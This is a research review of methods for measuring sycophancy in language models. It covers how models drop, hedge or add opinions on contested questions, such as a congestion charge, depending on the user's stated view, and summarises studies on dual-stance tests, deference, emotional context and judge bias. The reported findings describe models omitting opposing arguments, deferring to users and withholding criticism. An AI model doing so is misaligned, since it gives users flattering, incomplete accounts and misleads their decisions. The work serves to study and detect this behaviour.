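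Some opinions never appear as a sentence. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) uses a model to extract contested claims from tweets, with instructions to count hashtags and nicknames as evidence of the claims they invoke. It also includes statements that read as factual but make a point in context. Under the nickname rule, calling the congestion charge "the nurse tax" would count as expressing an opinion about fairness. Yao's filter could miss this opinion because it looks for statements and drops facts without evaluative content.

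### How well extraction works

Yao made three checks on the extractor:

- **Stability.** DeepSeek processed the same 50 responses three times. The average overlap between the resulting lists was 0.948, where 1 means identical.
- **Precision.** Yao read 398 extracted opinions and judged 98.2% of them correct. Claude Sonnet, acting as a model judge on 1,851 opinions, put the figure at 98.4%.
- **Independence from the extractor.** Kimi K2.5 repeated the extraction for 20 questions. The experimental conditions came out in almost the same order of diversity as with DeepSeek (a rank correlation of 0.986).

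These results support using the method as Yao did, to rank conditions by the average distance between many opinions. They give less support for using it to check whether a particular reply contains a particular objection. DeepSeek's and Kimi's lists for the same response had an average overlap of only 0.57 (the number of shared opinions divided by the number of distinct opinions across both lists). If the lists are equally long, about one opinion in four on each has no counterpart on the other. A third extractor, GPT-5.4-mini, divided the text more finely and found about 16 opinions per response, compared with 12 or 13 for the others.

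Neither precision check tested whether the extractor had missed any opinions. Missed opinions are the more serious error when measuring suppression, because an opinion the extractor misses looks the same as one the model left out. Yao was also the only human annotator.

Lai and colleagues did check for omissions, although they extracted facts and excluded subjective opinions. Their extractor, Gemma 3 27B, processed answers that GPT-4o-mini had written from news articles of different political leanings. GPT-4o-mini then judged 300 of the extracted facts and found 97.7% supported by the answer and 95.0% atomic, meaning that each contained a single proposition. In 99 answers, it found 31 claims that the extractor had missed, compared with 1,232 extracted facts, or about 2.5%. A blind human check of 50 facts found only 88% supported and 86% atomic. The human sample is small, but the gap is a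 reason not to rely on a model judge alone, and no human checked the low rate of missed claims.

Even a perfect extractor would find differences that have nothing to do with the user. Yao took one condition, in which DeepSeek answered without a persona, and randomly split its opinions into two halves. About 29% of the groups of similar opinions in one half had no close match in the other. A difference between two single replies may therefore be due to chance, and separating chance from bias requires repeated replies to each user.

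### Prominence

An opinion can be present in a response and still be easy to overlook. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) measured how much emphasis each argument gets. They asked eight models neutral questions on 28 contested topics: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Length limits ranged from 50 words to no limit, and they analyzed 6,645 responses.

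The researchers used an existing list of 243 key points, written by a professional debater, rather than extracting arguments from scratch. For each point on the topic, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the response expressed it, raised it only to dismiss it, or did not mention it. A fixed list avoids disputes over where one opinion ends and the next begins, but it has no entry for an unexpected argument. If the congestion list did not include other cities' regret, a count of key points would miss the opinion that the model added for the supporter. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan collect the words of such arguments in a separate pool.

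To measure space, they count the words that express only one key point and divide any shared words equally among the points they serve. In "uniforms reduce bullying and improve focus", each of the two arguments gets half of the word "uniforms". The formula for a key point *a* is:

*share of response = (words for a alone + a's portion of shared words) ÷ total words*

The count leaves out hedges, connectives and other words that carry no argument. A rougher count, using every word in a clause, is enough for the reply about the congestion charge. Of its 83 words, 39 express opinions for the charge and 26 express opinions against it, so supporting opinions make up 60% of the opinion text. Counting only undisputed opinions removes the shopkeepers' 11 words and raises the supporting share to 72%. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan call this kind of shift assertion asymmetry. They also record which side comes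 first, here the supporting one, and which arguments a model keeps when limited to 50 words.

The topics were grouped along a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian, and an economic axis, from left to right. All eight models gave libertarian and left-wing arguments more space and higher priority than the balance of the list would explain. These arguments also made up a larger share of the arguments the models included than of the list, except that Grok 4 included a slightly smaller share of left-wing arguments on economic topics. The economic results rest on only nine topics.

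Responses also opened more often with arguments for these sides. On social topics, 62.5% of responses began with a libertarian argument, and on economic topics 57.3% began with a left-wing one. The models dismissed 9.6% of authoritarian openings but only 2.0% of libertarian ones, a difference that does not appear in a count of opening sides. Because no user had stated a view, these results describe the models' leanings and cannot show whether the emphasis would change for a user on the other side.

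When the method is adapted to user stances, "dismissed" is the verdict most relevant to a weakened objection, but it is also the least certain. Haiku's verdicts matched each of two annotators' about 93% of the time overall, but only 80% and 82% of the time when it labelled an argument as dismissed. The annotators agreed with each other on just 78% of those cases. The rules also treat "some argue" as a hedge but "critics say" as a neutral attribution, so a model that switched to "critics say" for opposing opinions would not appear to be hedging them.

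Reply length affects all the counts. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model expressed more than 58.4% of the key points, so a missing argument is not suspicious in itself. At that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 881 words on average and Grok 4 wrote 280, and this difference explained most of the gap in how many arguments they covered. If a model writes longer replies to supporters than to opponents, a comparison should either match the lengths or report them with the counts.

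### Which errors create a false asymmetry

An extraction error has little effect on the measured gap between agreeing and opposing opinions if it affects every reply equally. Suppose an extractor finds 90% of the opinions in any text, and a model keeps 80% of agreeing opinions and 50% of opposing ones. The measured rates will be too low, at 72% and 45%, but the gap will only shrink from 30 points to 27. Splitting opinions too finely is also fairly harmless if the same extractor processes the reference set and the outputs, and Lai and colleagues took this precaution. If DeepSeek processed the reference set and GPT-5.4-mini split the outputs more finely, the extra fragments could look like added opinions.

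Other errors affect only one side of the proposition. If an extractor tends to miss arguments against the congestion charge, the supporter's reply will seem to contain fewer opposing opinions than it does, and the opponent's reply fewer agreeing ones. These errors offset each other when the test includes equal numbers of supporters and opponents. A test with only supporters would seem to show suppression of opposing opinions even if the model treated everyone the same.

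The remaining errors depend on how the model changes its wording for each user. Suppose the model keeps 80% of the opinions on each side but hedges those that oppose the user, and the extractor finds 90% of plain opinions and 70% of hedged ones. The measured rates will be 72% for agreeing opinions and 56% for opposing ones. The model does suppress opposing opinions by hedging them, but the 16-point gap would make it look as if it omitted more of them. Reversing the user's stance would not remove the error, because the model would then hedge the opinions on the other side.

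Politeness can have the opposite effect. "You are right to care about cleaner air" repeats the supporter's own view, and an extractor may count it as an agreeing opinion. Yao's extractor receives both the question and the response, and in a test of user stances the question would include the user's opinion. Giving the extractor a neutral version of the question would make it less likely to attribute the user's opinion to the model.

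Assigning an opinion to the wrong side does more damage than missing it, because the error takes the opinion from one side and adds it to the other. Even at 98% overall accuracy, such errors could be concentrated in hedged or attributed objections. A human audit should therefore report missed and mislabelled opinions separately for agreeing and opposing opinions, and for plain and hedged wording.

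## Measuring suppression and amplification

Let *p(o|u)* be the probability that opinion *o* appears in a reply when the user stance is *u*. Once replies are reduced to lists of atomic opinions, a researcher can estimate this probability by sending the same request many times in separate conversations and calculating the share of replies that contain the opinion. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan calculate a similar rate for requests without a user stance. They run each question five times at each length and count an argument as present only when the response asserts it. Five runs are enough to estimate an average over many arguments, but too few to estimate the rate of a single one. If an opinion's true rate is 60%, an estimate from five replies has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with about 9 for 30 replies.

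Suppression and amplification compare these rates with the rates for a user who states no view:

*suppression(u) = average of [p(o|no stance) − p(o|u)] over the opposing opinions*

*amplification(u) = average of [p(o|u) − p(o|no stance)] over the agreeing opinions*

Suppression and amplification are both positive when the model shifts towards the user. Negative suppression means the user reads more objections than someone without a stated view would, so the formulas also cover bias against the user.

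No published study appears to have extracted atomic opinions from replies to users with opposite stances and compared how often each opinion occurs. The measure described here combines presence rates and reference sets from studies of emphasis and of news coverage with opposed stances and controls from studies of sycophancy.

### The dual-stance test

Suppose the reference set contains ten opinions about the congestion charge, five for it and five against. The table gives invented rates for one model.

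| User | "For" opinions kept | "Against" opinions kept | Suppression | Amplification | Agreeing minus opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stance | 80% | 60% | – | – | – |
| In favour | 90% | 30% | 30 points | 10 points | 60 points |
| Opposed | 60% | 70% | 20 points | 10 points | 10 points |

The gap in the last column mixes two things. The model favours whichever side the user is on, and it also leans towards the charge itself. Its leaning widens the gap for the supporter and narrows it for the opponent:

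*gap for the supporter = stance effect + leaning = 60*

*gap for the opponent = stance effect − leaning = 10*

The mean of the two gaps, 35 points, is the effect of the user's stance. Half their difference, 25 points, is the model's leaning.

Testing only supporters cannot distinguish a stance effect, where the model favors the user's side, from a leaning, where it favors the same side for everyone. For example, another model might keep 90% of "for" opinions and 30% of "against" opinions regardless of who asks. Its gap is also 60 points for supporters, but it is −60 for opponents, so the stance effect is zero and the leaning is 60 points.

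Replies to users without a stance would also expose the second model, because its rates would not change. They also show that the first model's lean towards the charge is 20 points (80 minus 60), not the 25 calculated from the two gaps. The other 5 points arise because the model moves further for the supporter, whose gap grows by 40 points, than for the opponent, whose gap grows by 30. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) describes a similar limit in GPT-5.4 mini, whose responses moved towards the user only as far as the model's own stance on the topic allowed. A full test therefore needs replies to supporters, opponents and users without a stance.

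Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, shows that testing only one stance can mislead. The study gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a user's position on each of 25 topics and, in separate trials, the contradictory position, and asked whether it agreed. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it rejected the reverse claim about as often, which suggests a consistent preference rather than flattery. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it agreed with both positions more than 60% of the time, with an average of 93%. The prompt asked the model to play a friend in a casual conversation and to avoid a balanced analysis. That probably encouraged agreement, so the rates are weak evidence of how the model responds to ordinary requests for advice.

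Buchan measures sycophancy on a topic as the lower of the two agreement rates. This works for verdicts, because a model cannot sensibly agree both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. It would fail for atomic opinions. A fair reply about the congestion charge includes most of the opinions that agree with the user, whether the user supports or opposes the charge, so the lower rate would be high even for a perfectly even-handed model. The measure must therefore also include the rates for opposing opinions.

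Other studies apply the same logic to other outputs. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) compares a model's agreement under positive and negative wording. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) separates positions a model maintains against every simulated user from verdicts that follow whichever side the user argues. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) comes closest to counting opinions. Across 30 decision tasks, it examines the share of considerations in a chat that support the participant's initial leaning. The study also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate each transcript for agreement and flattery, and both ratings averaged above the neutral midpoint.

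The share of supporting opinions measures overall tilt well, but it cannot distinguish suppression from amplification. A model that starts with three opinions on each side can reach a 75% share by deleting two objections, or by adding six supporting opinions while keeping all three objections. In the second case, the user can still consider every objection.

### Strength and new opinions

An opinion can keep its place in a reply and lose its force. One way to measure this is to score each appearance as 1 if the reply asserts the opinion plainly, 0.5 if it hedges the opinion or attributes it to someone else, and 0 if it dismisses it. Weakening is then the loss of strength among the replies that still contain the opinion:

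*weakening(u) = average of p(o|u) × [strength with no stance − strength for u] over the opposing opinions*

Here *p(o|u)* must include replies that raise an opinion only to dismiss it, or the calculation would omit the worst cases. Suppose the opinion that the charge is unfair to low-paid workers appears in 60% of replies to users without a stance, always plainly, and in 30% of replies to supporters, always with a hedge. Its average strength over all replies falls from 0.60 to 0.15. Omission accounts for 0.30 of the fall and weakening for 0.15. For opinions that agree with the user, the corresponding calculation measures strengthening, such as when the model drops a hedge after the user declares support.

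The calculation has to be done separately for each opinion. If a model drops its mildest objections and keeps the most forceful ones, the average strength of the remaining objections rises even though none of them has become stronger.

New opinions need a different baseline because they are outside the reference set by definition. Counting them in the supporters' replies alone would overstate the bias, since even another batch of replies to users without a stance would contain some opinions that the reference set lacks, as Yao's random split showed. The remedy is to hold back some of the no-stance replies when building the reference set and count the new opinions in those as well:

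*added support(u) = new agreeing opinions per reply to u − new opinions on the same side per held-back reply*

If replies to supporters contain an average of 1.4 new opinions in favour of the charge and the held-back replies contain 0.5, the added support is 0.9 opinions per reply. New opposing opinions need a separate count, because a model may include every opinion in the reference set when it replies to a declared supporter and still treat her differently from other users by adding new objections.

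### Ceilings, floors and length

In the invented example, the reply to the supporter shows 30 points of suppression and 10 of amplification. This gap may reflect the starting percentages rather than a stronger tendency to hide objections than to add support. The "for" opinions started at 80%, so they could rise by at most 20 points, while the "against" opinions could fall by 60. Both changes were exactly half of the maximum possible. In the reply to the opponent, both were a quarter of the maximum (20 points out of 80, and 10 out of 40).

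Rescaling by the available room does not settle which effect is larger either, because suppression is again larger when measured in odds. The odds of a "for" opinion in the supporter's reply rise 2.25-fold, while the odds of an "against" opinion fall 3.5-fold. A claim that a model suppresses more than it amplifies is convincing only if it holds on more than one scale, or among opinions that started at similar rates.

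Buchan rules out this kind of artefact in a different comparison by using groups with similar starting rates. An intervention on the model's internal activations, intended to reduce sycophancy, cut agreement by 89% on the sycophantic topics and by 14% on correct factual statements. Agreement started above 90% in both groups, so the difference could not be due to one group having more room to fall. Agreement with false statements such as "the Earth is flat" was below 6% before the intervention. A test limited to those statements would have shown almost no effect, making the intervention seem to affect only sycophancy.

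Data from neutral questions indicate roughly how common ceilings and floors are. With limits of 50 to 200 words, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that only 13% to 22% of their key points, depending on the model, appeared in at least half of the runs at every length. Another 26% to 35% never appeared. At these lengths, ceilings probably affect a small group of standard arguments. Floors are the bigger problem because a model cannot suppress an argument for one user if it already omits that argument for everyone. It can still amplify the argument for users who agree with it, so a reference set built from an outside list will tend to show more amplification than one built from the model's own neutral replies.

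Reply length also links the two measures. With five reference opinions on each side, the model in the example includes an average of seven when the user states no view (four for and three against) and six when the user supports the charge (4.5 for and 1.5 against). If the reply to the supporter also contains one new argument for the charge, the total returns to seven. If reply length is fixed, a model whose only fault is adding support would have to leave something out, and the omission would count as suppression.

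Lack of space alone does not explain why every lost opinion is on the opposing side, so the user is still reading a biased reply. Giving the model more room would show whether displacement is the cause. If suppression then disappears, it is, and a longer answer would be a partial remedy. If suppression persists, the model is omitting the objections for some other reason.

A generous word limit acts as a request for a longer answer. With no limit, the eight models that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested wrote between 181 and 441 words on average. With a limit of 1,000 words, each wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much. Limits of 200 words and below did force the models to choose what to include, though under the 200-word limit Grok 4 used only 107 words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 190.

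Dividing by the length of the reply is a tempting correction, but it brings its own distortions. Lai and colleagues gave models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same event and asked a question about it, with no user stance. They define two measures of how many slanted facts get into the answer:

*density = slanted facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer*

*reproduction rate for a side = that side's slanted facts in the answer ÷ that side's slanted facts in the reference set*

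Llama-2-7B had the lowest density, 7.6%, but it reproduced 55% to 60% of the slanted facts available from each side, much like other models. Lai and colleagues attribute its low density mainly to including fewer facts. Padding would also lower density, because any fact from outside the reference set enlarges the denominator, and on a 500-question subset Llama-2-7B's answers were the longest of eight models, averaging 125 words. Reproduction rates are a better measure of suppression and amplification because the size of the reference set doesn't depend on how much the model writes.

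### Controls

A prompt that states an opinion is also longer and more personal than a neutral one, and it may contain new information. One control is to state an opinion on an unrelated question. The resident might say that the library should open on Sundays and then ask about the congestion charge. If the reply to her leaves out as many of the neutral reply's objections as the reply to the declared supporter does, the model is reacting to any expression of opinion and not to a stance on the charge. The unrelated opinion has to reveal nothing about her politics, or the model may infer a stance on the charge from it.

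Pressure can also change a model's answers when the user states no opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven classification tasks. The paper also cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's input is a question instead of an assertion. The supporter's and opponent's prompts should therefore match in form as well as length, and a finding based on one form may not hold for another.

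The most awkward difference is that the user's opinion may add new information. A user who argues for a position usually gives reasons, and a model may repeat them because they are relevant. Fu and colleagues compare prompts that contain the same short news item with evidence for both sides, and the user's opinion draws only on that evidence. They had GPT-4.1 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion for each of 450 items, without clues to the user's identity, and used a word search to check all 900 for such clues. Facts that only one user supplied therefore cannot cause a shift in the reply, but the user's wording may still draw the model's attention to facts on one side.

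The most important control attributes the same view to someone else. If "my neighbour supports the charge" removes as many objections as "I support the charge", the user has no special influence. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses an existing benchmark, Syco-Bench, which includes a test based on this principle that compares how much the model favours an idea when it comes from the user and when it comes from another person.

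### Rational updating and deference

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a user's opinion can itself be evidence. It tries to separate deference from reasonable changes of mind, and the third-person control is central to that attempt.

The model answers three versions of each question, stating a probability each time. The abstract version gives some evidence but no one's opinion. The third-party version adds that a person with a common first name believes a certain outcome will occur. The user version replaces the name with "I". The change in probability between the abstract and third-party versions measures the influence of an opinion as such, and the change between the third-party and user versions measures the extra influence of the opinion being the user's.

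Atwell and colleagues express these movements in log odds, the logarithm of *p ÷ (1 − p)*. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. The tasks were predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether an action would be socially acceptable in a given country.

| Model | From no opinion to third party | From third party to user |
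|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

Starting from 50%, the user's extra influence would move Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 52% and Llama 3.2 1B to 76%. Comparing GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.2 3B shows why including a third party is useful. A simple before-and-after test would give fairly similar total shifts, 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.55 for Llama 3.2 3B. But about four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's shift would also have occurred if the opinion had been a stranger's, while Llama 3.2 3B shifted only when the opinion was the user's.

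A second measure checks each model's probabilities against one another. The model first states how likely the outcome *X* is, and how likely the evidence *E* would be if *X* were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability it should assign to *X* after seeing *E*:

*P(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) ÷ [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)P(not X)]*

Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that shops will lose trade. It also estimates that takings are 80% likely to fall during a trial closure if the shops would lose trade, and 40% likely to fall if they would not. By Bayes' rule, learning that takings fell should raise its estimate of a loss to 57%. If its estimate is instead 62% when a stranger has predicted a loss and 72% when the user has, its error grows from 5 points to 15. The calculation doesn't require an external correct answer, so it also works for moral and political questions.

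The user's opinion usually increased this error when the model had already moved too far on the evidence, because it pushed the model further. When the model had not moved far enough, the same push brought it closer to the rational estimate. For GPT-4o-mini, the error changed by +0.097 in the first case and −0.104 in the second, but by only −0.012 overall. Atwell and colleagues rightly refuse to call the second effect an improvement, because the user's opinion was a bad reason for the model to change its estimate.

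The two measures do not fit together perfectly. The rational estimate in the formula uses only the evidence *E* and gives the user's opinion no weight, although the framework begins with the idea that the opinion may deserve some. The comparison with a third party is meant to account for that weight, but the opinion of a stranger called Emma may not deserve the same weight as that of a resident who knows the street. The comparison can also err in the other direction, because a model may guess that a user who quotes only Emma agrees with her, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge. The third-party step then includes some deference to the user.

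The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by training Llama 3.2 1B on 600 of its own most consistent estimates. The extra influence of the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the influence of the third party rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so much of the apparent gain came from the model now shifting towards the third party's view too. When the researchers took five samples per question instead of one, the total shift towards the user's view grew from 0.51 to 0.77. Training the model to prefer the more consistent of two estimates worked better, reducing the total shift whether they took one sample or five. Adjusting the stated probabilities to fit known outcomes made the models more consistent but left their shifts towards the user almost unchanged.

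Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, show on newer models that the choice of third party can reverse the result. They gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) multiple-choice questions from an academic knowledge test and attributed a wrong answer to various sources. Users swayed the models more often than neutral third parties did, but apparently credible sources, such as experts and reference works, swayed them far more often than users did. The user therefore seems to get special deference when the control is a neutral third party, but less weight than others when the control is an expert.

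The researchers also told the models whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. This made little difference to how often the models' answers followed the user's false belief. At least on factual questions, this is evidence against the idea that the models had the correct answer but gave the false one to please the user. It does not show that the models gave the user's belief the right weight.

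A model can also score low on deference because it is generally reluctant to change its answers. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. In half of the questions, the suggestion was correct and the model's first answer was wrong, so Opus's lower rate is not clearly an advantage. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly warns about interventions that reduce the user's influence without protecting useful updating. A dual-stance test should therefore include a condition in which the user gives real evidence that should change the reply.

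Models do not seem to weigh a user's credentials as a rational reasoner would. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' mistakes at nearly the same rate whether the users described themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced, with differences of at most 4.4 points for any model. Seo and colleagues found the same insensitivity. Shapira and colleagues, however, found that models followed an outside source more often as its stated record of accuracy improved. The studies used different models and wordings, so the contrast is only suggestive.

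All of this work concerns a single answer or probability, and the case for updating is weaker for atomic opinions. Suppose an objection to the congestion charge appears in 60% of replies when no stance is given, 50% when the neighbour supports the charge and 30% when the user does. By the logic of BASIL, 10 points of the fall are a response to hearing an opinion and 20 are deference to the user. Even the 10 points are hard to defend, because a sensible person's support may be a reason to think better of the charge overall, but it is no reason to stop mentioning what it would cost low-paid workers.

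### Asymmetry in explanations

A text can favour one side in ways other than which opinions it includes and how strongly it states them. *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (Han, 2026) examines where an explanation places causes, whom it holds responsible, who gets the benefit of the doubt and whether it treats a complaint as reasonable. Both residents might read, in equally plain words, that shopkeepers fear a loss of trade, but one reply could explain the fear by the shops' thin profits and the other by a habit of resisting change. A list of atomic opinions would show this difference only if the extractor recorded each explanation as a separate opinion.

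Han varied the social group in the prompt but not the user's stance. Each of 32 situations came in three forms. The first changed only the group label, for example by describing either a Black or a White employee whom colleagues keep interrupting in meetings. The second replaced the labels with roles, such as a speaker whose authority others tend to question and one whose authority they take for granted. The third restored the labels and added evidence for or against a particular explanation.

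The three forms are meant to show what a difference between two replies depends on. A difference that appeared when the labels changed became less stable under the other forms in 12 of the 32 situations in the run with GPT-5.1, and in 11 in the run with GPT-5-mini. Comparing labels alone would have overstated bias in about a third of cases.

The same procedure could improve a test of user stances. Suppose a model gives supporters and opponents of the congestion charge different accounts of the charge's effect on trade. The researcher could add the same sales figures to both prompts and rerun the test. If the accounts converge, the model had been using the user's stance to fill a gap in its information. If they still differ, the model is interpreting the same evidence differently for different users, which is harder to excuse.

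Han's suite is a small prototype, and its scores depend heavily on the instructions given to the model judge. With an older scoring prompt, differences were larger when labels changed (0.94) than when roles changed (0.53). A prompt that listed specific features reversed the order on the same GPT-5.1 run (0.66 for labels and 0.94 for roles), and a judge that compared the two explanations side by side gave 0.34 and 0.72. A second human reader broadly supported the original reading in 8 of 20 selected cases. In six others, the readers disagreed about what the difference was or how strong it was. The remaining six were difficult because they involved a pattern across several replies, which scoring each reply separately did not capture.

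### Judge bias and grouping by topic

Comparing conditions removes some judge errors. Fu and colleagues subtract each model's score on the neutral prompt from its score on the prompt with an opinion, assuming that the judges' own bias is roughly the same in both conditions. If a judge places every reply two points too far to the left, the subtraction cancels the error.

A judge that overlooks opinions on one side is more troublesome. If it detects every "for" opinion in the invented example but only two-thirds of the "against" opinions, the measured gap rises from 60 points to 70 for the supporter and falls from 10 to −13 for the opponent. The stance effect drops from 35 points to 28, while the apparent leaning rises from 25 to 42. When the test includes both stances, a one-sided judge distorts the estimate of the model's leaning more than the estimate of how far it follows the user.

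Subtraction doesn't correct for a judge that reacts to the user's stance itself. A judge that reads "I support the charge" in the prompt may check the reply more strictly for flattery, so it should see the reply without the prompt and without any opening remark that repeats the user's view. The order and origin of the replies should also be hidden from the judge. Human checks need to cover replies to both users, because high agreement on neutral replies doesn't show whether the judge compares the replies to the two users accurately.

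The analysis must also account for the similarity between replies on the same topic. A model may defer to users about school uniforms and resist them about vaccination, so 100 more replies about uniforms add almost no information about vaccination. Consider a hypothetical test with 20 topics and 50 pairs of replies on each, where the stance effect has a standard deviation of 20 points between topics and 30 points between pairs on the same topic. The standard error is 4.6 points when the calculation accounts for the grouping by topic, but only 1.1 points when it treats the 1,000 pairs as independent.

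Lai and colleagues allow for it by resampling whole questions 10,000 times and recalculating the result each time. In all four models they compared, slanted facts from right-leaning articles appeared in the answer more often than slanted facts from centrist ones, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, but the interval for each difference included zero. When they regenerated the answers to 100 questions, the reproduction rates for a single side had a standard deviation between runs of up to 7 points, more than twice the largest difference.

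Resampling whole topics does the same for a dual-stance test, as long as all replies to both users stay together. It also helps in deciding whether to add topics or replies. In the imagined test, doubling the number of topics reduces the standard error from 4.6 points to 3.2, while doubling the number of replies per topic reduces it only to 4.5.

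## Answers to contested questions when the user states a view

Chat models leave out one side's facts or arguments about three times as often when a user gives an opinion on a policy as when the user gives none. Fu and colleagues found this by testing 13 models on news items about 450 US policy dilemmas in the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. In one item, investment in new renewable-energy projects rose by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs rose by 12% after stricter air-quality standards took effect.

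The models commented on each item in up to 200 words. The user disclosed an opinion for one side, a political group, both, or neither. The groups were the nine that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, identified in 2021, from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. The table gives the share of comments that at least two of the three model judges flagged.

| What the user disclosed | Omits one side's facts or arguments | Treats one position as the only defensible one |
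|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Political group | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

In Fu and colleagues' results, a group profile alone had about 60% of the effect of a stated opinion. This suggests that replies to users who disclosed only their group were not balanced, although the paper describes them as appearing so. The profiles described each group's politics, so the result does not show how models would treat someone who mentioned only their age or religion.

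The judges also rated how far each comment leaned, from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Disclosing both a political group and an opinion moved this rating by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, depending on the model, well below the 6.6 to 10.5 points expected from adding the separate effects. Omissions, however, rose by the sum of the separate effects: 11 percentage points for a group, 19 for an opinion and 30 for both. A comment's lean can therefore level off while its coverage of the other side keeps getting worse. The comparison is not exact, because the opinions in the combined condition imitated the voice of the political group and those in the opinion-only condition did not.

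Fu and colleagues found that, across 13 models, those that followed a user's stated opinions more tended to follow the user's group less (a rank correlation of −0.76). They measured the gap between a model's ratings when the user's opinion or group leaned right and when it leaned left. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 10.3 points for opinions and 4.6 for groups. For Kimi K2.5, it was −5.2 for opinions, meaning its comments moved away from the user's stated view, and 15.8 for groups. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right, following a stereotype of the user rather than the stated opinion.

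Giving a model a political persona did not keep users from swaying it. In a further test with five models, the persona changed the positions their comments took but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user could move them.

The flags apply to whole comments, so they measure how many replies were one-sided, not how many opinions were missing from each reply. They also do not record which side's arguments were missing, and in Kimi K2.5's case these may often have been the user's own. The rates combine left-leaning and right-leaning users, which could hide that a model accommodates only one political direction.

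### Yes-or-no questions

A user's stated belief has much less effect on one-word answers. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested six models on ten topics, ranging from abortion and the French Revolution to gravity. For example, the user might say that abortion is totally justified, then ask either whether it is totally justified or whether it is totally unjustified. In other prompts, the user stated the opposite belief. Across all prompts, a model that ignored the user's belief or always said yes would match that belief in 50% of its answers.

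Across the six models, the share of answers matching the user's belief ranged from 47% for Llama 3.3 70B to 57% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano (54%) were significantly above 50%, and even that is doubtful because the test treated ten repeats of each prompt as independent, giving 800 answers per model from only 80 prompts. If Qwen nearly always gives the same answer to a repeated prompt, its result is only about 1.2 standard errors above chance. The test also looked only for shifts towards the user's belief. On the French Revolution, answers matched the user's belief only 43% of the time, which may reflect bias in the other direction.

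Explicit instructions had a far larger effect. Users asked the model to focus on evidence for or against their view. They did not ask for a different verdict, but the verdict still matched the requested side in 59% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 84% from Gemini 3 Pro. The rate was 75% even for the statement that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, where some explanations discussed curved surfaces.

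These results are compatible with the large changes in coverage that Fu and colleagues found. Every answer in the yes-or-no test came with a brief explanation, and on subjects such as abortion the models tended to give only arguments that supported their verdict. Adas and colleagues did not count these arguments or check whether the choice of arguments depended on the user's belief. The two experiments also differed in that users in one stated a belief in a single sentence, while users in the other argued for it with some emotion.

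### Criticism and the user's mood

A model may also withhold criticism because of how the user feels. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 400 posts defending unpopular opinions. The models evaluated each post as a third party's account and, separately, replied to it as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 labelled the position each reply took.

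In the personal conflicts, the models withheld between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the critical judgements they had made when the same post came from a third party. Changes in the other direction were rare, with Llama turning 4% of its favourable judgements into critical ones and Claude turning none. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because the third-party prompt asked for a comment on the post, while the user's message contained only the post. This difference matters less for the conflicts than for the opinions, because people who describe a conflict want to know whether they were in the wrong.

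The comparison between moods avoids this problem because the post and the request stay the same. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, the researchers noted that the user had recently been sad, angry, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. On average, loneliness raised the rate of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. The researchers conclude that models treat emotion as a sign of vulnerability. But joy had 60% of the effect of loneliness, so any personal detail might produce much of the increase. The researchers could have tested this with an emotionally neutral note, such as that the user had been learning to bake.

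On the unpopular opinions, models tended to stop taking a position when the user was in a negative mood. They were more likely to replace a mixed verdict with no verdict, and generally less likely to replace it with full agreement. When the user was angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that became non-committal rose by 63 percentage points, although this figure is based on only about 38 posts. A non-committal reply can suppress opposing opinions without amplifying agreeing ones, so a test that measures only agreement would miss this effect.

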